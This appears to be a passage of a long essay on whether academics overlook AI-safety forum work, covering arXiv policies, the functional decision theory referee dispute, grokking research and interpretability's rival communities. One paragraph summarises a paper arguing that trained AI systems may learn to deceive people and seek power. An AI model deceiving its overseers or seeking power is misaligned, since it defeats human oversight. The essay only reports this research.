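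| Report of a project that modelled arguments about AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 |

Rice's conversion took 109 to 149 hours, more than five times as long as writing the post. The ratio is slightly inflated because Rice had done most of the reading and thinking as part of another project. Some of that time improved the paper. Manheim valued the additional text, figures and citations, but not the hours spent on margins or on making the style more scholarly.

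Neither Rice's paper nor the one on Goodhart's law clearly met Hendrycks's 300-hour standard, but both got onto arXiv. The Goodhart paper was cited 7 times in its first year and about 50 more times by 2022. Google did not yet show any citations for the other two papers, which were a year old.

Many of the objections to tool AI and to Russell's off switch appeared in comment threads or short posts. Hardly anybody would spend 100 hours turning a single comment into a paper, so arXiv could have made these objections easier to find only if someone had collected them into a survey.

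Manheim also admitted to reinventing something himself. He had posted a paper to arXiv on "dynamic safety envelopes", a method for overseeing unsafe systems, without realising that work by Christiano and others had already superseded it. He called the paper "poorly researched" and thought, in retrospect, that he shouldn't have posted it. If a regular forum contributor could overlook work by Christiano, one of the best-known writers there, an outsider could certainly do so in good faith.

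### Who should bear the cost?

In "Publish or Perish" (2023), David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, wrote that safety researchers outside universities had told him they were too busy to write for machine learning conferences. He concluded that funders might have to make grants conditional on work that academics could follow.

He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to talk to them and nobody more experienced arrives to show that their work is obsolete.

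One reader answered that outsiders didn't have to talk to anybody, since they could follow a link to the Alignment Forum. Another thought it more likely that researchers were right about the burden of academic writing, or exaggerated it because such writing is boring. Krueger replied that he wasn't saying people built the moat on purpose. Their motives matter less to a citation dispute than the effect, which is that experts who don't come across the work can't cite it.

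The reader who doubted Krueger's explanation agreed that the forums were a risky place to leave an idea. This reader wrote that, because of the way academic prestige works, people who only post on LessWrong are "vulnerable to having your ideas stolen". The comment is one of the few in which a forum writer explicitly raised the danger of scientists taking credit, but it doesn't mention anyone who had done it.

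Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objected to the assumption that publishing was nearly always worth the time. He thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would cut the amount of actual research by half or more. He expected academics such as Krueger and the members of Russell's centre to keep explaining alignment to other scientists, so good ideas would "trickle out" through them.

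Manheim thought this was the wrong calculation, because the author does the work of publishing while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a write-up takes 120 hours, brings the author comments worth 20 hours and saves 60 other researchers 3 hours each. The field gains 200 hours for 120 hours of work, but the author loses 100 hours and so has little reason to do it. Byrnes could reply that 120 more hours of his research might be worth more to the same people than the 200 hours they would gain from the write-up, and for some projects he would be right.

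A professor who hears an argument from a colleague or a student will probably credit that person, or nobody. Forum writers who relied on their ideas spreading this way can hardly complain when a professor leaves them out in good faith. Those who deliberately kept their work quiet have even less reason to complain. One commenter in Brauner's discussion noted that some researchers don't publicise reports for fear of speeding up AI development.

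When Byrnes wrote about a neuroscientist's work, he would sometimes email them a draft and ask for comments. He believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas as a result than if he had spent the time on journal papers. Manheim called him unusually proactive and doubted that the typical forum writer would do as much. In a dispute over credit, a dated email would also be evidence that the scientist had seen the idea.

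### A scientist who did read the forum literature

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the off-switch paper, gave his side in a long Twitter argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. The site later published the exchange as *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*. Hadfield-Menell said he had read a lot of what he called a "weird jargon-y literature" and was confident he understood it well from 2014 to 2016, but stopped following it closely after that.

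He stopped because of how people from the forums had treated him, not because their work was hard to find. He said that for ten years they had come to his office and approached him at conferences to convince him that CIRL, his framework for robots that learn what people want, did not solve alignment. He had never thought it did, and saw it as a language for analysing possible solutions.

Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts about CIRL, and that Hadfield-Menell had never commented there to correct the misunderstanding. He said readers had naturally relied on Russell, the better-known co-author, who made larger claims. Hadfield-Menell replied that they should have judged the idea by the paper. Lawrence Chan, a former student at Russell's centre, recalled that a colleague had explained Hadfield-Menell's view on the Alignment Forum and linked to a podcast interview about it,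 but few readers seem to have noticed.

Here a scientist complained that forum writers hadn't read the relevant paper, and the man who ran the forum complained that the scientist hadn't posted there. Each thought the other should have looked where his own side published.

Hadfield-Menell said that experiences like this affected "how much I cite LW" and whether he recommended the site to his students. No other scientist in these cases has said as openly that he leaves out forum work for reasons other than not knowing about it. If he meant optional background reading, that is his choice, but under the conference rules, irritation would not justify leaving out posts that had given him an idea. Nothing suggests that he did this, and his off-switch paper had credited MIRI.

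He also recalled that other machine learning researchers had engaged with his paper only superficially because it "dared to cite Bostrom" and took Yudkowsky and Omohundro seriously. This is one man's recollection, but if he was right, other young researchers may have learned not to cite those writers.

During the argument, Arun Jose, who works on alignment, said that academics entering the field often showed it little respect, "not doing even the most basic forms of lit review". He clarified that he meant people who had started in the last couple of years, not Hadfield-Menell, who agreed that many of them hadn't done their homework. Neither named a paper, so readers can't check whether the complaint was fair to any particular author.

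Others said the same about the forums. Esben Kran, who had come to AI risk through Stephen Hawking rather than LessWrong, criticised forum writers who invented their own notation for fields with 60 years of existing work. A commenter on Krueger's post had given the example of LessWrong posts on "semiotic physics", which applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new.

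### Recent changes

Conceptual papers have become harder to put on arXiv since Brauner wrote his post. At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Moderators had previously let such papers in at their discretion but were receiving too many, partly because language models make them quick to write. Acceptance at a workshop, where MIRI's report on corrigibility appeared, is generally not enough.

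arXiv's restriction on position papers and review articles in computer science affects forum writers more than most. Much of their best work argues for a position, and a survey of old forum objections would be a review article. Hendrycks had recommended arXiv's "Computers and Society" category for conceptual pieces, but the restriction also applies there because the category is part of the computer science section. Forum writers can still use a philosophy archive such as PhilPapers, or the Open Science Framework, where Byrnes put a long series of posts after arXiv rejected it.

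Alignment researchers now have more places to publish new results. In the Twitter exchange, Hadfield-Menell said he had just run a conference track on AI alignment in which authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names. Another participant pointed to regular workshops, a conference on controlling AI systems and LessWrong's annual selection of about 50 outstanding posts. A scientist who wanted an introduction could start with that selection. But these options do little to help scientists find an objection made in a 2012 comment, because conferences publish new work.

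Better search may help more, because a scientist can now describe a proposal in ordinary words to an AI system with web access and ask whether anyone has criticised something similar. The scientist no longer needs to know the forum's name for the idea, though the system may miss or misreport a discussion.

### How much the excuse covers

That forum work was hard to find is a good excuse for a scientist who reached an idea alone, used different words for it and had no particular reason to look at the forums. Among the cases here, this excuse fits Hinton best. It doesn't excuse overlooking Omohundro's conference paper or Bostrom's journal articles, which any academic search would have found, or failing to credit an idea that the scientist had already learned from a forum writer.

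The excuse is weaker when an author knows the forums, but an author can know that LessWrong exists without having read it. Reading 100 posts about CIRL at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, not counting comments. That is too much to ask of somebody who mentions the subject in one sentence of an interview, but reasonable for somebody proposing a research programme that will occupy a team for years, especially since they can save most of that time by asking a colleague who knows the literature.

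"Managing extreme AI risks" had 25 authors, and two of them, Brauner and Krueger, had publicly discussed how forum work goes unnoticed. Michael Cohen, lead author of "Regulating advanced artificial agents", had shared one of his own papers on LessWrong years earlier. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, he complained that readers there had shown no curiosity about it. Each paper therefore had at least one author who knew where to look for forum work, so the missing references must have another explanation.

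Bengio could fairly use this excuse for his May 2023 essay on AI scientists, but he could hardly use it after defending the essay on LessWrong, where readers were comparing it to tool AI. His 2025 paper still left out Karnofsky. Cohen also co-authored that paper. A commenter under LessWrong's copy of the essay had mentioned Karnofsky, so anyone on the team who looked up the forum's reaction could have found the name.

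## The reply that forum work was not reviewed, and what reviewers found

Someone who finds a post like Karnofsky's can still decline to rely on it because no referee has checked it. One forum user who showed LessWrong articles to machine learning researchers reported that some of them assumed journals had reasons for rejecting the author, though often no journal had seen the work. Forum writers have sometimes sent their work to outside reviewers, including a theory of rational choice, an analysis of a small neural network and a summary of the main arguments about misaligned AI.

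### A referee explains himself

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a replacement for the two standard accounts of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, people should choose the act that will cause the best results. Under *evidential decision theory*, they should choose the act they would most like to learn they had chosen. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. If somebody predicts your choice by working through your reasoning, the predictor is running the same procedure, and under FDT you should pick the output that leads to the best results overall.

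Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time shows you two open boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and is empty otherwise. You see both boxes full. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because you will then have $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT compares the average winnings of people who would leave the $1,000, about 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, with those of people who would take both, about 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So under FDT, you should leave the $1,000, even though you can see the million.

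Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions, but they rejected the paper, which had already been through one round. Schwarz thought it could probably have appeared after a few more rounds, and denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He said highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

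Schwarz disagreed with the theory but didn't count that as a reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convince him either. He thought a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place its point correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first of these standards.

Schwarz's hardest technical question was about how FDT handles impossible suppositions. FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which is like considering what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption of this kind, including both that the second box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for handling such suppositions. Schwarz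 couldn't see why they needed them, since they could ask instead what would happen if the agent were the kind of person who takes one box, and such people do exist.

Schwarz also found that the paper confused two questions. The first is what you will get if you take the large box when it is empty, and the answer is an empty box. The second is what would have happened if FDT had recommended taking one box, and the answer is that the predictor would probably have filled it. Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if the second answer also answered the first question, and Schwarz advised them to drop the first question.

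Another complaint was that the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals depended on how Yudkowsky and Soares measured performance. They limited the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. A causal decision theorist would answer that the box problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what the predictor has already put in the boxes.

Most of these complaints are about presentation, and the authors could have dealt with them without giving up the theory. The gap in the mathematics is more serious, but they had admitted it.

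### The missing philosophers

Schwarz also wrote that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals the paper didn't mention: Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier argued that it is rational for people to become disposed to cooperate with others who share the disposition, and then to act on it even when they would gain by cheating. Fisher and Gauthier, like Yudkowsky and Soares, started from cases in which people with a reputation for acting against their immediate interest do better.

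In the preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares do credit several predecessors. They list Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", work by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, a book by Gary Drescher, and a LessWrong post by Wei Dai. They don't cite Fisher or Gauthier's book. The journal may have received a different version, because a sentence Schwarz quotes from the submission is worded slightly differently in the preprint. If the submission had the same reference list, his complaint was accurate but narrower than it sounds.

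Schwarz gives no date or journal for Fisher's paper in the reference list of a later post, so he had apparently faulted two forum writers for overlooking an unpublished manuscript. He was entitled to, since a good referee tells authors about relevant work wherever it is. But if Yudkowsky and Soares should have known about the manuscript, a computer scientist can't dismiss a relevant forum post merely because no journal published it.

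Schwarz cited the preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares in the same list, although he had helped explain why a journal turned it down.

### Would you pay the blackmailer?

The replies on LessWrong were mostly about Schwarz's examples. In the best-known one, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT may tell you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz called this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to be left alone.

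When Schwarz's post came up in an open thread on LessWrong in January 2019, one reader objected that his example was logically impossible, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten anyone who would refuse. Another reader pointed out that Schwarz's blackmailer could make mistakes, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had considered fallible blackmailers themselves. The first reader eventually agreed that there was more than one version of the problem.

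In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's blog claimed that Schwarz had made a major mistake, because FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose that exposure would cost you $1 million, and that blackmailers always threaten people who would pay. If you would pay, you lose the amount demanded. If you would refuse, you lose on average $1 million multiplied by the chance that a blackmailer threatens you by mistake. FDT therefore refuses a demand for $1,000 only if this chance is below 1 in 1,000, and a demand for $1 only if it is below 1 in a million.

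Schwarz answered that such a reliable blackmailer is possible, which is all his example needs. He was right that FDT can recommend accepting ruin to save $1, but the commenter was right that it does so only when the blackmailer is almost unbelievably good at predicting people.

In the most admired reply in the LessWrong thread, a reader argued that someone holding a blackmail letter can't be sure they are real. They might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, whose refusal would protect the real one. Another reader couldn't see how anyone could doubt their own existence, and added that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't argued for any such view in the paper, so it was premature to blame philosophers' rigidity for its failure to persuade them.

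In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong user went through Schwarz's examples one by one but set aside the numbered points from his report as not relevant to the post's purpose. Schwarz replied underneath that they were relevant, because FDT was still only a sketch and he doubted that anyone could complete it. Neither discussion seems to have addressed how FDT relates to Fisher's and Gauthier's proposals.

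### The theory in a leading journal

Levinstein and Soares published a paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. It is one of the discipline's most prestigious journals, and Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher. MIRI had announced a draft in March 2017, about three years before publication.

Philosophers disagree about what to do with the predictor's boxes, so Levinstein and Soares relied on other cases. In one, Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted where you will be, and his predictions are always right. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus. Only the climb lowers your payoff, by 1,001 units. Surviving adds 1,000, and dying on Olympus adds 1,501 because you get to talk to the gods. The table gives your payoff for each combination of your location and Death's.

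| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Causal decision theory treats Death's location as fixed. In every column, either city beats Olympus, so the theory recommends going to a city, where you will meet Death and get nothing. FDT considers only the combinations in which Death has predicted correctly. These are worth 0, 0 and 500, so FDT recommends climbing Olympus. Evidential decision theory also recommends climbing, and Levinstein and Soares used a different case to argue against that theory.

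The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* claims less than the rejected paper did. It calls its account a sketch and leaves the treatment of impossible suppositions to future work, conceding that FDT will be underspecified without one. It names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as having proposed related ideas, and says that the theory developed through "largely unpublished" dialogue between several collaborators.

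The manuscript also describes FDT as a generalisation of earlier work, but has the words "citations redacted" in place of the references. Authors remove such references to stay anonymous to referees. A referee who read this version could not have judged whether the authors had properly credited their forum predecessors.

The published paper avoids several of the faults Schwarz had found in the other paper. The referees may deserve some credit for that, but so may Levinstein, who knew what philosophers expect. Its publication also shows that the theory's origins on the forums didn't make it unpublishable.

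### A network that learned to add

Neel Nanda's case was different because the people who turned his work away weren't reviewing it. In August 2022, Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of *grokking* on the Alignment Forum. Researchers at OpenAI had found this effect in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network may first memorise its training examples and fail on all others, then suddenly get the others right after much more training.

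Nanda wanted to know what such a network was doing inside. He trained one to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. He found that it treats numbers as positions on a circle. If each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, or 37 steps. The network does this at several step sizes at once, which makes it easier to tell neighbouring answers apart.

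This also explained the sudden improvement. The network develops the circular method gradually while still relying on memorised answers. Its performance on new examples jumps when training removes those answers, long after the method has begun to form.

Nanda first printed the post as a PDF and sent it to arXiv, which rejected it. Dan Hendrycks said that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently had a positive impression of the content, and he thought the formatting was largely to blame. Nanda hired somebody for about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected the new version too, without explanation.

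Nanda and Lieberum then wrote a fuller version, "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", with three co-authors. It focused on quantities that reveal the network's hidden progress before its performance improves. ICLR accepted it for its 2023 conference and placed it in the top quarter of accepted papers. It was also on arXiv by January 2023.

arXiv's two refusals were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the research. A scientist who had ignored the post in 2022 because it wasn't even on arXiv would have missed a result that expert reviewers soon rated highly. The reviewers judged the later paper, of course, and the additional work may have made a difference.

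Their approval didn't settle how networks do this kind of arithmetic. In a 2023 conference paper, "The Clock and the Pizza", Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks sometimes learn a different method. They didn't show that Nanda was wrong about his own network, only that nobody should assume every network works the same way. Nanda's critics could hardly have found this by rereading his post, since it took new experiments.

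### Forum arguments in academic form

In the same month as Nanda's post, Richard Ngo put the first version of "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" on arXiv. He acknowledged that the paper explained its claims through an imagined training process, as Ajeya Cotra had done in a 2022 report published on the forums. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined Ngo for later versions, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference.

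Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that companies could produce dangerous AI systems if they keep training them roughly as they do now. A system rewarded for behaviour that people approve of may learn to deceive them, because deception sometimes earns more approval. It may also learn goals that it keeps pursuing in situations unlike its training. If those goals are ambitious, the system has reason to seek power, because power is useful for many different goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

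The paper came to rely more on evidence. Ngo first argued for concern using the imagined training process. In the ICLR version, he and his co-authors also reviewed early evidence that real systems had some of the properties they described, and in 2025 they added more direct observations. Reviewers at a machine learning conference would naturally want such evidence, but much of it didn't exist in August 2022, so the wait for publication improved the paper partly because AI systems changed.

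Ngo's arguments from the forums passed peer review in a paper that made their origins clear. Scientists who thought informal posts did not belong in a reference list could now cite the refereed paper.

### Safety researchers who miss earlier work

Academics make the same complaint about forum writers. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly dismiss your work as duplicating research you had never heard of.

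The best-known dispute concerns *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace how two communities came to study it separately. Language-processing researchers had been examining the insides of their models for years. They would, for example, train a small second network, called a probe, to detect whether a model's internal activity contained information such as whether a word was a noun. A newer community, with close ties to AI safety, called its research "mechanistic interpretability". Nanda did much to popularise it.

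Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic":

- In the narrowest technical sense, the research has to show what causes the model's behaviour.
- In a broader technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies.
- In a narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work by the newer community.
- In a broad cultural sense, it covers the whole field of interpretability.

The cultural uses of "mechanistic" can make earlier work hard to find. If two researchers use the same method but only one calls it mechanistic, a newcomer who searches for that word finds only that researcher's work.

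Stephen Casper, a doctoral student in Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, had made the complaint on the Alignment Forum itself in 2023. He thought safety researchers working on interpretability were too isolated and reinvented or renamed topics that others were already studying. One of his examples was their interest in single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Other researchers had long worked on *disentanglement*, which means getting a network to represent different features separately. The two problems aren't identical, but work on each is relevant to the other.

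Since then, the two sides have worked together more. About thirty researchers wrote "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025), a long survey of the field, including Nanda, Casper, and academics such as David Bau and Mor Geva, who had built their careers outside the forums. Such collaboration makes future omissions less likely, because someone on the team will know the other side's literature.

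Philosophers have made the complaint more harshly. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blogger sympathetic to the LessWrong community reports, without giving a count, that virtually all similarly sympathetic analytic philosophers think its members often make philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. One of those who replied to the critique on LessWrong wrote, also without a count, that many of today's most accomplished philosophers work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant number of them accept some form of functional decision theory.

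Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues looked at the wider culture in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They analysed online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

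The study supports the idea that safety researchers could easily overlook outsiders' work. If people learn the field from a forum, get career advice there and compete for prizes that other members award, they have little need to read anything else. But many academic fields also train, hire and reward their own members, and a study of one community can't show that its members miss more earlier work than researchers in other fields do.

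### Comments instead of referees

A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong claimed that forum publication has all the virtues of peer review without the massive downsides. He argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas everyone can read the comments on a forum post, and authors don't wait months to get them. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a good test of this claim because both a referee and the public examined the theory.

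Comments did correct some mistakes. The LessWrong user who answered Schwarz had analysed a slightly different version of the box problem from the one Schwarz described. After Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter, pointed this out, the user added a correction to *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*. In the comments on that post, Schwarz withdrew his description of FDT's advice as insane in a case where two identical people must each decide whether to betray the other, though he still thought the advice was wrong.

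The most impressive comment appeared on Schwarz's blog. He had written that situations like the one with the boxes practically never arise in the real world. Almost four years later, a commenter signing as "D" described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote. Schwarz changed the example to three human pilots who have the same information and vote on whether to continue or divert.

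Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something has gone wrong and that diverting would be safer. Under causal decision theory, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, and the plane diverts even though all three have good reason to continue. Schwarz, who defends the theory, called this perplexing "at first glance" and admitted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

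Comments can also turn up earlier literature. In March 2019, another reader of Schwarz's blog recommended a 1991 article by the philosopher John Leslie in the journal *Mind*. In Leslie's example, a person who kills a bird with a stone ensures that their perfect clone does the same. Leslie applied this idea, which is close to the central idea of FDT, to the problem with the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't cite the article in their preprint, and Schwarz's published comments don't mention it.

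LessWrong's readers did worse on this point. They had Schwarz's remark about Fisher and Gauthier to read, but they argued about blackmail instead. Much later, when a forum user asked whether academics had really never thought of anything close to FDT, another user mentioned disposition-based decision theory and said Schwarz had brought it up.

Forums can attract experts such as the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019, partly because academic decision theorists had said so little about the theory in public. In his main example, you must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that you can see and that will kill you if you take that box, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. Functional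 decision theory implies that you should take the left box, because people who would take it even when they see a bomb in it almost never find one there, and so almost always save $100.

MacAskill warned readers that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments, and neither he nor the people he criticised were obliged to reply. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have dealt with a referee's objections, but a forum post stays up even if its author reads a sound objection and does nothing. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the debate over FDT has reached an impasse, with both sides refusing to give up their intuitions.

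Once the journal had rejected the paper, however, nobody could require Yudkowsky and Soares to add the missing references. They first posted the preprint on arXiv in October 2017. The revised version of May 2018, which came before Schwarz's published report, doesn't mention Fisher, Leslie or *Morals by Agreement*.
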